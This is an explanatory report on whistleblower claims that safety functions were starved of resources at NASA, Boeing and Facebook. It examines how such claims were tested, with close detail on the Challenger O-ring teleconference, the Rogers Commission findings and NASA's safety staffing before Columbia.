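# Whistleblower claims of starved safety functions at Facebook, Boeing and NASA, and how they were tested

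## What the insiders alleged and what it takes to test such a claim

A whistleblower is someone who works inside an organisation, or did until recently, and reports danger or wrongdoing there. Many whistleblowers report a single defect, such as a bad part or a false figure. Others complain that the organisation has lost the ability to find defects. They are concerned with its *safety function*, which is the staff, budget and authority assigned to finding and stopping hazards, whatever the unit is called. A *resource claim* is an allegation that this function had too few people or too little money, time or authority.

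Commissions, congressional committees, regulators and courts spent years examining three disputes over safety functions, leaving a long public record. The disputes arose at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol in the 1980s, at Boeing around the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and at Facebook (now Meta) in 2021. Employees of AI companies have since made similar complaints about their employers.

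### The three cases

Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's solid rocket motors in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, one of the company's seal experts, warned its vice president of engineering in a memo that the failure of a joint would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Letters of Note's *The result would be a catastrophe* (2009) reproduces the memo. It also made a smaller complaint about resources, that the team meant to fix the seals existed only unofficially. Boisjoly wrote in an account at the Online Ethics Center that a first attempt to form the team on 19 July "virtually failed" and that it held its first official meeting on 15 August. Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, about a minute into its flight, killing its crew of seven. President Reagan ordered an inquiry by the Presidential Commission on the Space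 Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. Boisjoly read his memo aloud to the commission that February. The commission also examined NASA's own safety function, called safety, reliability and quality assurance, or *SR and QA*. Safety staff studied hazards, reliability staff worked out whether components would perform as planned, and quality assurance staff policed procedures and inspections. In February 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, with another crew of seven, and investigators again examined the size of its safety workforce.

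Several people at Boeing raised concerns about different parts of the company. The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, according to *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Ed Pierson, a former Boeing manager, raised concerns about production quality that appear in a congressional report on the aircraft, according to his law firm, Constantine Cannon. In early 2019, factory inspectors near Seattle objected to a plan to drop thousands of quality checks. One said the changes would endanger safety to lower costs, the Everett Herald reported. Another dispute concerned *delegated certification*, in which the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's designs on the agency's behalf. The House committee that investigated the MAX questioned this practice, though Plane & Pilot's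 *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes it as nearly universal among manufacturers. Boeing then faced a federal fraud charge. In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX. Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports that a Delaware court has since dismissed a suit that blamed Boeing's directors and officers for the problems behind the blowout.

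The Facebook case rests mostly on one person, Frances Haugen. She joined in 2019 as lead product manager for civic misinformation and later worked on counter-espionage, according to her statement to the Senate (Haugen, *Statement of Frances Haugen*, 2021). Both jobs were on what Facebook called *integrity teams*, which worked against misinformation, hate speech, covert influence and similar abuse. Haugen left in May 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents. She complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, and leaked the documents to the Wall Street Journal (*Whistleblower to Senate*; EPIC, *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower*, 2021). On 5 October 2021 she testified before a Senate subcommittee. Facebook rejected the claims and, the BBC reported, pointed to the significant sums it had spent on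 safety. Several US states later sued Meta over harm to children and over its public statements.

In the table below, the dates of the Boeing prosecution come from the Fifth Circuit. The dates of the Meta cases come from Hendrix's *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (2026), PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) and Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

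| Date | Case | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 1985 | NASA | Boisjoly warns Morton Thiokol's management about the O-rings |
| January 1986 | NASA | Challenger breaks apart after launch |
| June 1986 | NASA | The Rogers Commission reports |
| February 2003 | NASA | Columbia breaks up on re-entry |
| October 2018 | Boeing | First 737 MAX crash, in Indonesia |
| January 2019 | Boeing | Inspectors object in the press to planned cuts in inspection |
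| March 2019 | Boeing | Second 737 MAX crash, in Ethiopia |
| September 2020 | Boeing | A House committee's majority staff publish their report on the MAX |
| January 2021 | Boeing | The Justice Department charges Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and defers prosecution |
| October 2021 | Facebook | Haugen testifies to the Senate |
| January 2024 | Boeing | A door plug blows out of an Alaska Airlines jet |
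| November 2025 | Boeing | A judge dismisses the criminal charge at the government's request |
| March 2026 | Facebook | A New Mexico jury sets a $375 million penalty in a child safety case |
| August 2026 | Facebook | Meta settles with 47 states for $17 billion |
| September 2026 | Facebook | A second New Mexico jury finds 26 public statements wilfully deceptive |
| October 2026 | Facebook | A judge orders Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion |

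The insiders in these three cases, which people often cite together, made different allegations. Boisjoly and the other Challenger engineers worked on the seals and mainly warned of a technical hazard. It was the investigators who found that NASA had reduced its safety staff, and the Rogers Commission was surprised that no witness had mentioned that staff in many hours of testimony. Boeing's insiders alleged pressure to build aircraft faster and a weakening of the inspections meant to catch the resulting mistakes. Only Haugen complained directly that teams were too small. The Washington Examiner's *Facebook whistleblower accuses tech titan of ignoring foreign espionage operations* quotes her telling senators of Facebook's "consistent understaffing of the counterespionage, information operations, and counterterrorism teams". Boisjoly was right about the O-rings, which is good evidence that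 engineers can spot a failing part but rather weak evidence that employees are right when they call their department understaffed.

### Five statements inside one complaint

The claim that safety was starved usually contains five separate claims: that resources fell or were low, that they were too low for the work, that leaders knew, that the organisation misled outsiders, and that somebody came to harm as a result. Each needs its own proof, but officials also combine them. After the March 2026 verdict, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said that Meta's executives had known of the harm to children, had ignored what their own staff told them and had "lied to the public", as quoted in JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026).

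An invented factory makes the differences easier to see. It produces 1,000 valves a day and employs 100 inspectors, so each inspector has ten valves to check. Management cuts the inspectors to 60 and doubles output to 2,000. Each inspector now has 33.3 valves, and the load has risen 3.3 times:

(2,000 ÷ 60) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 100) = 3.33

An inspector leaves and tells a newspaper that the factory starved safety.

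The fall in the number of inspectors from 100 to 60 is a *staffing fact*, meaning a countable statement about a safety function, such as its headcount, budget share or number of inspections. Payroll and production records settle it. The headcount alone misleads a little, because it fell by 40 per cent while the load more than tripled, so anyone checking should ask for both. Counts also change as people repeat them. GeekWire, drawing on the machinists' union newspaper, traced the figure for Boeing's inspector cuts to the company's own slides, which listed 451 jobs affected in 2019 and "potentially a similar amount" in 2020. The Hill's *Despite 737 scrutiny, Boeing pushing ahead with plan to replace inspectors* reported this as a plan to cut roughly 900 inspector jobs, although it also reported that the inspectors would move to other jobs. That figure also describes a plan, not cuts already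 made.

Whether 60 inspectors were too few is an *adequacy judgement*, the view that a given level of resources was too low for the task. Payroll records alone can't settle it. Suppose each inspector has 480 working minutes a day. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 33 valves take 330 minutes and each inspector has enough time. If it takes 30 minutes, an inspector can check 16 valves a day, the whole group can check 960, and more than half the valves go out unchecked. Management may answer that new machines make fewer bad valves, so not every valve needs checking. Boeing argued along these lines. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Boeing's overhaul of quality controls hits inspector jobs* describes a plan to redesign parts and add automation, and so to drop checks that the company saw as unnecessary. Management could be right, but deciding that takes a standard from outside the dispute, such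 as a regulator's rule, a time study or a count of faults that customers found. Haugen's word "understaffing" is an adequacy judgement with no staffing fact attached. Her written statement to the Senate gives no headcount either, so both the headcount and the standard for judging it had to come from elsewhere.

Suppose next that the insider says the factory's director knew. The director signed the cut and so knew the headcount, but may not have known that bad valves were leaving the building. The best evidence of that knowledge would be a *contemporaneous document*, meaning a memo, message, log or chart made at the time of the events, before anyone knew the outcome or expected a dispute. It also matters who received the document. Boisjoly's superior stamped the July 1985 memo "company private", and according to the Online Ethics Center account it had a very limited distribution until the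 commission heard it. The memo is therefore strong evidence of what Morton Thiokol's vice president knew, but almost no evidence of what NASA knew. Evidence about NASA has to come from something like the briefing that its headquarters received on 19 August 1985, in which a chart marked the joints between motor segments as the "highest concern". That chart concerns seals, though, and gives no sign that anyone told headquarters its safety staff was short-handed.

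Whether a factory deceived anyone depends on what it told people outside it. If its brochure promises that an inspector checks every valve, and the inspection log shows 960 checks out of 2,000, a customer has a case. Without that promise, the customer may have no case, however thin the inspection. A well-staffed factory can also deceive its customers. Hendrix describes how the jury in the second New Mexico trial worked through 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives one at a time. Some concerned hate speech and misinformation, the subjects that integrity teams worked on. A jury can find such a statement deceptive without deciding how many people those teams needed.

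Then a valve bursts and injures someone. The *causal claim* is the assertion that harm would have been avoided or reduced had the safety function been better resourced or heeded, and it is much the hardest of the five to prove because it concerns something that did not happen. Take the version of the factory in which a proper check lasts 30 minutes, and suppose that an inspector who checks a faulty valve finds the fault nine times in ten. For every 1,000 faulty valves made at the doubled rate of output, the results are these:

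| Inspectors | Valves checked daily, of 2,000 | Faulty valves caught, of 1,000 | Faulty valves shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 960 | 432 | 568 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 720 | 280 |
| 125 | 2,000 | 900 | 100 |

Keeping all 100 inspectors would have stopped about half of the faulty valves that went out (288 of 568). So there is a roughly even chance that the cut let this particular valve through, even though the workload tripled and the log is damning. Hiring enough people to check every valve would have stopped 82 per cent. Two honest experts could give those two answers and disagree only about what the factory should have done. The log may help, since a valve that somebody checked and passed would probably have got through anyway.

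This reasoning applies only to faults that inspectors look for. An inspector compares a valve with its drawing, so if the drawing is wrong, 125 inspectors will pass the valve as readily as 60. At Boeing, the Fifth Circuit attributed both MAX crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with changes to a flight-control system called MCAS. Factory inspection could have been dangerously reduced without contributing to those crashes. Official bodies tend to word causal findings carefully for this reason. The Rogers Commission wrote that with a properly working safety programme, the Challenger accident "might have been avoided".

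### Who does the testing

A *forum* is an accident commission, congressional committee, regulator or court that tests a claim. A claim is *substantiated* when a forum that examined evidence beyond the insider's word found it at least partly true. Press coverage, however thorough, does not substantiate a claim, and neither does a settlement. Meta's agreement to pay the states $17 billion, reported by PBS News, ended a trial, and the amount is weak evidence of what a jury would have found.

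Lawsuits matter partly because they can uncover records the insider may never have seen. In the stage of a lawsuit called *discovery*, each side must hand over relevant internal records and answer questions under oath. The invented factory would have to produce its payroll, its inspection log and the director's messages.

Many insiders reach court another way, by filing a *retaliation claim*, which alleges that an employer punished someone for raising a concern. Whether the concern was correct is a separate question. *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit* (Popa, 2026) describes a suit alleging that Wisk Aero, to meet a deadline, cut software testing that the FAA required, and then fired the manager who reported it internally. A court could find the firing unlawful without deciding whether the testing was good enough. It could also find that the testing fell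 short but that Wisk fired the manager for some other reason.

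## The Challenger engineers' warnings and the Rogers Commission

### The joint and the cold

Workers stacked the steel segments of each shuttle booster at Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Engineers called the joints made there *field joints*. At each one, a tongue on the rim of one segment slid into a U-shaped channel on the rim of the next. Two rubber O-rings ran around the joint, one behind the other, with heat-resistant putty between them and the burning fuel. When the motor lit, the rising pressure was supposed to push on the putty, compressing the air behind it and driving the nearer O-ring (the *primary*) into the gap between the metal parts. The other (the *secondary*) was a backup.

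In 1977 Morton Thiokol tested a case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The tongue and channel bent away from each other instead of closing up, widening the gap by as much as 0.052 inches (1.3 millimetres). The rings therefore had to spring outwards fast enough to follow the moving metal. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, wanted a redesign. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that October that leaving the joint alone was "unacceptable". Thiokol disagreed and the design stayed. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Marshall's managers did not accept until 1982 that the secondary ring would stop working as a backup once the motor reached 40 per cent of its maximum pressure. They reclassified the joint as a single point whose failure could destroy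 the shuttle and kill the crew. In March 1983 NASA headquarters waived its own rule requiring a backup, and flights continued.

Cold makes rubber slower to spring back. Boisjoly compared using a cold O-ring to shoving a brick into a crack, and a warm one to a sponge. In early 1985 his colleague Arnold Thompson measured the effect by squeezing an O-ring between two plates and then pulling the plates slightly apart, at roughly the speed of an opening joint. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, longer than the 0.6 seconds or so in which a booster builds up most of its pressure. At 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

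Engineers called it *erosion* when hot gas burned into an O-ring that had already sealed, and *blow-by* when gas got past a ring that had not yet sealed. They feared blow-by more because the gas then burned away the rubber much faster. In January 1985, a shuttle launched after several days of exceptional cold, with its O-rings at a calculated 53°F (12°C), and had blow-by in two field joints. It was the first time gas had got past a primary ring in a field joint, and the gas turned the grease behind the rings black.

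The seals could also fail in warm weather. In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from a booster that had flown in April at 75°F. The primary ring had never sealed and had burned to a depth of 0.171 inches, nearly twice the maximum the company had calculated. The secondary ring had begun to erode too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a *launch constraint*, a formal order to resolve a problem or explain it away before the next flight. He then waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight.

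### The memos of 1985

Boisjoly wrote his memo of 31 July 1985 five weeks after that discovery. In another memo nine days earlier, he had warned that Thiokol might lose its contract to a competitor, or NASA might lose a flight, unless the company found a solution soon. In the later memo he asked management to assign the seal team to the problem full time until it finished. Jack Kapp, the manager of the applied mechanics department, signed it in agreement.

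Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, made the resource claim more plainly. He opened a report on 1 October with the word "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the task force and that colleagues in manufacturing and quality had too much other work. *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002) reports that in September Boisjoly also listed the data the team needed, including the air temperature at each launch, and received none of it.

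Richard Cook, a budget analyst at NASA headquarters who estimated what technical problems might cost, had separately heard the same concern. In a memo of 23 July 1985, he told his superior that engineers regarded the charred seals as a threat to flight safety as well as to the budget, and that a failure during launch would be catastrophic. He was passing on what engineers had told him, so the memo adds little to the technical evidence, but it is more useful as evidence of what people at headquarters knew six months before the accident. The New York Times published it on 9 February 1986, three days after the Commission's first hearing.

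In its 19 August briefing to headquarters, Thiokol passed on its engineers' alarm about the field joint. It called the lack of a good secondary seal "most critical" and urged NASA to fix it as soon as possible. But the Commission also reproduced the briefing's advice that it was safe to keep flying, provided that each joint passed a leak check at 200 pounds per square inch and met some other conditions.

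More staff might not have prevented the accident. Robison and colleagues write that waiting for a new joint would have stopped flights for about two years, and the launch came only six months after Boisjoly's July memos, so even a fully staffed team could hardly have replaced the joint in time. It might still have collected the temperature records and run the tests that the engineers turned out to need on 27 January. This is believable, though it is a more modest causal claim than people usually make about Challenger.

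### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

High crosswinds had just forced NASA to postpone the launch to the next morning. Lawrence Wear, who ran the motor project at NASA's Marshall center, started the discussion by asking a Thiokol manager whether the company had any concerns about the cold forecast. Ebeling gathered the engineers in Utah at about 2.30 p.m. Florida time, then telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, who obtained a forecast of 22°F (−6°C) overnight and 26°F at the planned launch time. McDonald wanted an engineering decision, not a management one, so he asked Ebeling to involve Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering.

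Thiokol raised its concerns with Marshall in a short call at 5.45. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, thought the company was recommending a delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from Houston. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions for the right people to look into, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

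The main teleconference began at about 8.45 p.m. and linked people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. The Commission later listed 34 participants, none with a job title in safety, reliability or quality assurance. Thiokol's engineers presented about 14 charts, some of them handwritten. Boisjoly argued that cold would stiffen the rubber and thicken the grease, so the primary O-ring would seal more slowly. The secondary ring could probably stop any gas that passed the primary in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, but after that it was less likely to do so, and the primary might still be leaking. Lund concluded that NASA should not launch until the O-rings reached 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight.

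NASA's managers then challenged the engineers. When asked to put a number on his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't, and that he knew only that the forecast was "away from goodness". Somebody pointed out that a flight in October 1985 had also had blow-by, with its O-rings at 75°F. Mulloy asked Joseph Kilminster, who headed Thiokol's booster programmes, for his recommendation, and Kilminster backed the engineers. Mulloy replied that nothing in their data changed the reasoning on which the shuttle had been flying for years. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. At about 10.30 Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line.

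The break lasted half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, opened it by saying that they had to make a management decision. Thompson walked up to the managers and sketched the joint on a pad, but gave up when he saw that he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly tried to persuade them with photographs of the blackened grease. By his account, he and Thompson were the only two who kept arguing strongly against launching, though no engineer spoke in favour of it. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, made the decision without polling the engineers. They reasoned that the primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as it had on the worst earlier flight and still work, and that the secondary would seal if the primary did not. Since 1982, NASA's classification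 of the joint had ruled out relying on the secondary.

While the engineers in Utah had their line on mute and could not hear, McDonald made a different argument to Mulloy and Reinartz at Kennedy. He could see why they objected to a limit of 53°F, but NASA had supposedly qualified the motor only for 40 to 90°F, and the forecast was well below 40. Mulloy answered that this range referred to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", since so much fuel would barely cool even if the air outside fell to 100 below zero for several hours. He said he wouldn't want to explain such a launch to a board of inquiry. McDonald's argument was arguably better than the one on Thiokol's charts, because it relied on an existing limit rather than a trend in the data.

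Kilminster came back at about 11 p.m. and read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Half an hour later, Reinartz and Mulloy phoned Aldrich about rough seas that might stop ships from recovering the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Challenger took off at 11.38 the next morning with its joints at about 31°F (−1°C).

### How strong was the engineers' evidence?

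Thiokol's charts gave O-ring temperatures for only two earlier flights with blow-by, one at 53°F and one at 75°F. Boisjoly had inspected both boosters and knew that the colder one had let through far more gas, but a sceptical listener could take the pair as proof that temperature made no difference. Other results were reassuring. Four motors that Thiokol fired on the ground had sealed with their O-rings at a calculated 47 to 50°F. Mulloy also cited two gas tests at 30°F in which an O-ring had sealed, although he conceded to the Commission that Marshall had run them in a test device, not a real joint.

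The Commission later compiled joint temperatures and damage for every flight. Of the 24 before Challenger, one lost its boosters at sea. The other 23 divide as follows:

| Joint temperature | Flights | With erosion, heat damage or blow-by in a field joint |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66 to 81°F | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had no bearing on damage, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would fall among the seven damaged ones is

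C(7,4) ÷ C(23,4) = 35 ÷ 8,855 ≈ 0.004,

or about 1 in 250. That somewhat overstates the case, because the dividing line between cold and warm comes from looking at the results. There was also a rival explanation. In 1984 NASA raised the pressure of its leak check on the field joints to 200 pounds per square inch, which blew holes in the putty and gave hot gas a path to the rings. All four cold flights came after this change. But among the 15 flights with the higher pressure, the damage still affected four out of four cold flights and only two out of 11 warm ones. The pattern was there, although nobody on the call had it in front of them.

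Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, blamed the engineers for this in his book *Visual Explanations*. He noted that their charts omitted 92 per cent of the launch temperatures, including those of every undamaged flight. He drew a single graph of damage against temperature and argued that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing it. AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design* goes further and states that the graph would have saved the crew.

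Robison and colleagues replied that the engineers never had those temperatures, because Boisjoly had requested them in September without success. Even with air temperatures, they said, the engineers would have had to calculate how far the rings had cooled on each occasion. They also objected that Tufte had mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, and had scored damage in general when the engineers were worried about blow-by. Boisjoly was defending himself, and the reply reconstructs, 16 years later, what the engineers privately thought, which was that no shuttle should fly until somebody found the cause, but that they had already lost that argument in August. Its main point is still sound, because one can't fault the engineers for failing to plot numbers they had asked for and not been given. The objection about mixed temperatures is weaker, since the pattern also appears in the Commission's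 joint temperatures.

The graph probably would not have settled the matter. Hardy and Thiokol's managers could accept that cold might slow the primary ring because they thought the secondary would hold if it did, and a graph of past damage doesn't address that. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, identified a deeper problem when he questioned Boisjoly. Five of Challenger's six field joints held, so a prediction that the seals would fail in the cold would have been wrong about five of them. The engineers could show that the risk had grown, but NASA seemed to want proof of failure, and no chart could have supplied that.

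### How the Commission tested the account

In a closed session on 10 February 1986, McDonald told the Commission that Thiokol had first recommended against launching. The Online Ethics Center credits him with alerting the Commission to the teleconference. In testimony that the Commission heard again on 14 February, he said that the data were "not totally conclusive" but that things were "going in the wrong direction". Harwood's *Voyage Into History* (1986) recounts that the Commission then announced that the decision process "may have been flawed" and asked NASA to keep anyone involved in it off the agency's own investigating teams. The Rogers Commission's *Report to the President* (1986) says that NASA had appeared to withhold information from the public for several days after the accident.

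McDonald's disclosure needed corroboration, because he had been in Florida and could not have known what the managers in Utah said during the break. The Commission questioned the main participants under oath, in public, in late February, and its staff interviewed several of them again in March and April. It also obtained Thiokol's charts, the fax in which Kilminster signed the final recommendation, and the paperwork from the reviews that had certified the flight as ready. On 2 May it held a closed session to take witnesses through particular documents, which its chairman thought unsuitable for a public hearing.

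The witnesses agreed that Thiokol had advised against launching and then reversed itself. Mulloy, Hardy and Lund, who were among those with most to lose, all confirmed this. The witnesses differed over how much NASA had pushed the company. McDonald had testified that NASA "directed" Thiokol to reassess its data, which Mulloy denied. Lund's account reconciles the two reasonably well. He said that Marshall rejected Thiokol's reasoning and asked the company to consider some other points, and that Kilminster then asked for the break.

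Mulloy also faced questions about a remark that became notorious: "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He accepted that he might have used some of those words while complaining that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, but he believed that only people in the room at Kennedy had heard them. McDonald's part in the call is less clear than his testimony alone suggests. Mulloy and Hardy both recalled that he spoke up just before the break and asked Kilminster to consider Hardy's point about the secondary O-ring. Hardy took this as support for launching.

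The documents contradicted Mulloy's testimony on one point. When Rogers asked him whom he had told about the O-ring problem, Mulloy answered "Everyone, sir" and said the readiness reviews would confirm it. The Commission searched several inches of paper from the reviews for Challenger's flight and found no mention of the problem. Aldrich searched the records of earlier flights and found some references to erosion, but the later ones described it as no cause for concern.

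### What the Commission found, and where it held back

The Commission found that the accident was caused by the failure of the seals in the joint between the two lower segments of the right booster, and that no other part of the shuttle had contributed. It also found that the joint's design was too sensitive to several factors, including cold.

The Commission largely upheld the engineers on the decision to launch. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their own engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". It criticised Marshall for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them. Jesse Moore, the NASA official in charge of space flight, testified that nobody had told him of Thiokol's objections, as did Aldrich and the launch director.

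The Commission's finding that Thiokol's managers acted to please their main customer goes a little further than the testimony. Mason said that the remarks from Marshall had made little difference to him. Lund described confusion over what Thiokol had to prove. The company was used to showing that its motor was ready, but that evening its managers found themselves trying to prove that it would fail. Boisjoly said he had felt pressure himself but would not speak for management. The motive is plausible, but the Commission inferred it and quoted no manager who admitted it. The Commission also did not accuse anyone of knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. It thought that during the readiness reviews neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers had believed the O-ring damage was critical.

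The Commission also wavered over what would have happened if the warning had reached more senior officials. In one place it called a launch "highly unlikely" had the decision-makers known all the facts, and in another it wrote only that the launch "might not have occurred when it did". The testimony of William Lucas, Marshall's director, supports the more cautious wording. Lucas said he was certain he would have objected had he known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. Yet he also admitted hearing on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol had initially advised against flying below 53°F, and he was satisfied after looking at Kilminster's fax. Lucas had no formal role in the launch decision, but Aldrich and Moore might have reacted the same way if they had heard of the objection together with its signed withdrawal.

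The Commission also questioned Rockwell's claim to have warned NASA that launching was unsafe. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, the part of the shuttle that carried the crew, had worried that morning about ice on the launch pad. Rocco Petrone, the president of its shuttle division, testified that the company had considered the launch unsafe and had made sure that its managers in Florida told NASA so. One of those managers recalled telling NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich remembered hearing of a small extra risk that nobody could quantify, with no request to stop. John Peller, Rockwell's vice president of engineering, said he had never used the words "no-go". Rockwell made no further objection to Aldrich after the nine o'clock meeting, which took place more than two and a half hours before the launch. The Commission called Rockwell's position ambiguous and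 declined to find that it had recommended against launching, but it also called NASA's decision to launch amid that much ice questionable.

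## NASA's safety workforce from Challenger to Columbia

### Who checked the shuttle in 1986

NASA employed safety staff, but nobody represented safety on the teleconference before Challenger's launch or on the team of managers that made the main decisions during the countdown. In "The Silent Safety Program", a chapter of its report, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described where the safety staff worked, whom they answered to and what they failed to notice.

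The chief engineer at NASA headquarters was in charge of safety, reliability and quality assurance for the whole agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality and another spent a tenth, which together is less than two working days a week.

Far more safety staff worked at the NASA centres that ran the shuttle. Johnson Space Center in Houston, home of the programme office, had many, but they lacked expertise in the boosters and other hardware that Marshall managed. At Kennedy, most of the safety offices reported to the people responsible for getting the shuttle ready to fly. Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, Wiley Bunn, worked under the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the hardware that Bunn's staff checked. George Hardy, who had criticised Thiokol's advice on the call,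 was deputy director of the same department. A quality engineer who joined the call and backed Thiokol's engineers would have contradicted one of his own bosses.

The Commission made six findings about this system. Two were that staff cuts at Marshall and headquarters had "seriously limited capability" and that Marshall's safety workforce had shrunk while the shuttle flew more often. In another, it criticised NASA for putting safety offices under the managers whose work they checked. The other three concerned unclear rules for reporting problems, the near absence of any analysis of trends in O-ring damage, and incorrect records. More staff would not obviously have fixed all of these problems.

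Staff numbers partly explain the missing trend analysis. Damage to the field joints' O-rings became much more common from the tenth shuttle flight onwards, and Bunn admitted that Marshall had the data and that, once assembled, it "just jumps off the page at you". One person could have tabulated two dozen flights in a day or so. Finding the cause would have taken longer, because NASA had made several changes at about the same time. It had stopped inspecting O-rings at Kennedy, doubled the leak-check pressure, switched putty, reused more motor casings and brought in a new contractor to assemble the boosters.

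Other failures had little to do with headcount. Johnson had plenty of safety engineers, but it gave up the information they needed. In 1983 its safety director, Martin Raines, proposed that the centres stop reporting flight safety problems and trends to the programme office, and the office agreed. He later said the old rules were unproductive once NASA regarded the shuttle as operational. During 1984 and 1985 Marshall sent a monthly list of unsolved problems to many people, but Johnson's only copy went to a flight control engineer. Neither Raines's staff nor the programme's managers received one.

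The records were also wrong. NASA had stopped counting on the field joint's second O-ring as a backup, but most of Marshall's and Thiokol's problem reports continued to describe the joint as having one. A database at Marshall still described it that way five weeks after the accident.

### Counting the safety staff

The Commission's chapter gives no headcount for Marshall and cites an interview with Bunn as evidence of the cuts there. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found that NASA as a whole had about 500 professional civil servants in SR and QA, 71 per cent fewer than in 1970, which implies roughly 1,720 in that year. NASA's total workforce had fallen 39 per cent, from about 36,000 to 22,000, over a period the committee did not date precisely. If the two periods match, NASA went from one safety professional for every 21 employees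 to one for every 44.

The 71 per cent figure should be treated with some care. It is measured from 1970, when NASA was still sending crews to the Moon, which makes the later cut look especially deep. NASA attributed the fall to the end of in-house flight programmes and the transfer of some functions to other parts of its centres. Inspectors from the Defense Department and the contractors had also taken over much of the checking. Rocketdyne, one of the shuttle's main contractors, had raised its quality staff to nearly 40 per cent of its manufacturing workforce.

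The number of people checking shuttle parts therefore fell by less than the figure suggests. But a contractor's inspectors work for the company they inspect, and the House Committee on Science and Technology thought that NASA's contracts gave those companies more reason to save money than to look for faults. Under the contract for preparing the shuttle for launch, the contractor could earn a fee of up to 14 per cent of the contract's value for keeping costs down, but no more than 1 per cent from the fee that took account of its safety record.

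NASA told the committee that, despite having fewer quality staff, it had missed no checkpoint that might have contributed to the accident. The committee replied that the quality assurance representative at Thiokol had checked off tests of how temperature affected the O-ring seals when nobody had run them. Staffing figures would not reveal this failure, because the post was filled. The committee concluded that the cuts had weakened NASA's oversight of safety work, but also that nobody had properly assessed the effect of moving safety tasks to other programmes and closing research facilities. The fall in staffing across the agency is well established, but Marshall's share of it is much less certain.

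### The new safety office

The Commission recommended a headquarters safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have "direct authority" over safety work throughout the agency. In July 1986 the administrator, James Fletcher, created the office and abolished the post of chief engineer. George Rodney, from the aerospace company Martin Marietta, became the first associate administrator for safety.

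NASA described the other changes in a follow-up report the next year. Each centre appointed a safety director who reported to the head of the centre, and Marshall and Kennedy took reliability and quality assurance out of their engineering departments. NASA began building a shared database of problems and trends, and a channel through which employees and contractors could report hazards to an independent agent if their managers did not respond. A new panel on flight safety, under the astronaut Bryan O'Connor, reported to Rodney. NASA also expected to increase its civil service safety staff by about 24 per cent in 1987 and 35 per cent in 1988. Starting from the House committee's figure of 500, that gives

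500 × 1.24 × 1.35 ≈ 837,

which is still just under half the number in 1970.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the official inquiry into the loss of the second shuttle, the reform never gave the associate administrator direct control of safety work across NASA. The centres kept their own safety organisations, which reported to the centres' directors and got most of their money from the programmes they oversaw. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that NASA still had no "independent and effective safety organization" and urged it to fund safety centrally. NASA did not do so before Columbia's last flight.

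Under this arrangement a programme in effect bought safety work from a centre, and its budget determined how much it could buy. Safety managers therefore had reason not to annoy the shuttle programme, which paid for their work. People whose jobs depend on a programme know it could withdraw its money, so the Board did not need to show that anyone had threatened to do so.

### Cuts and contracting-out in the 1990s

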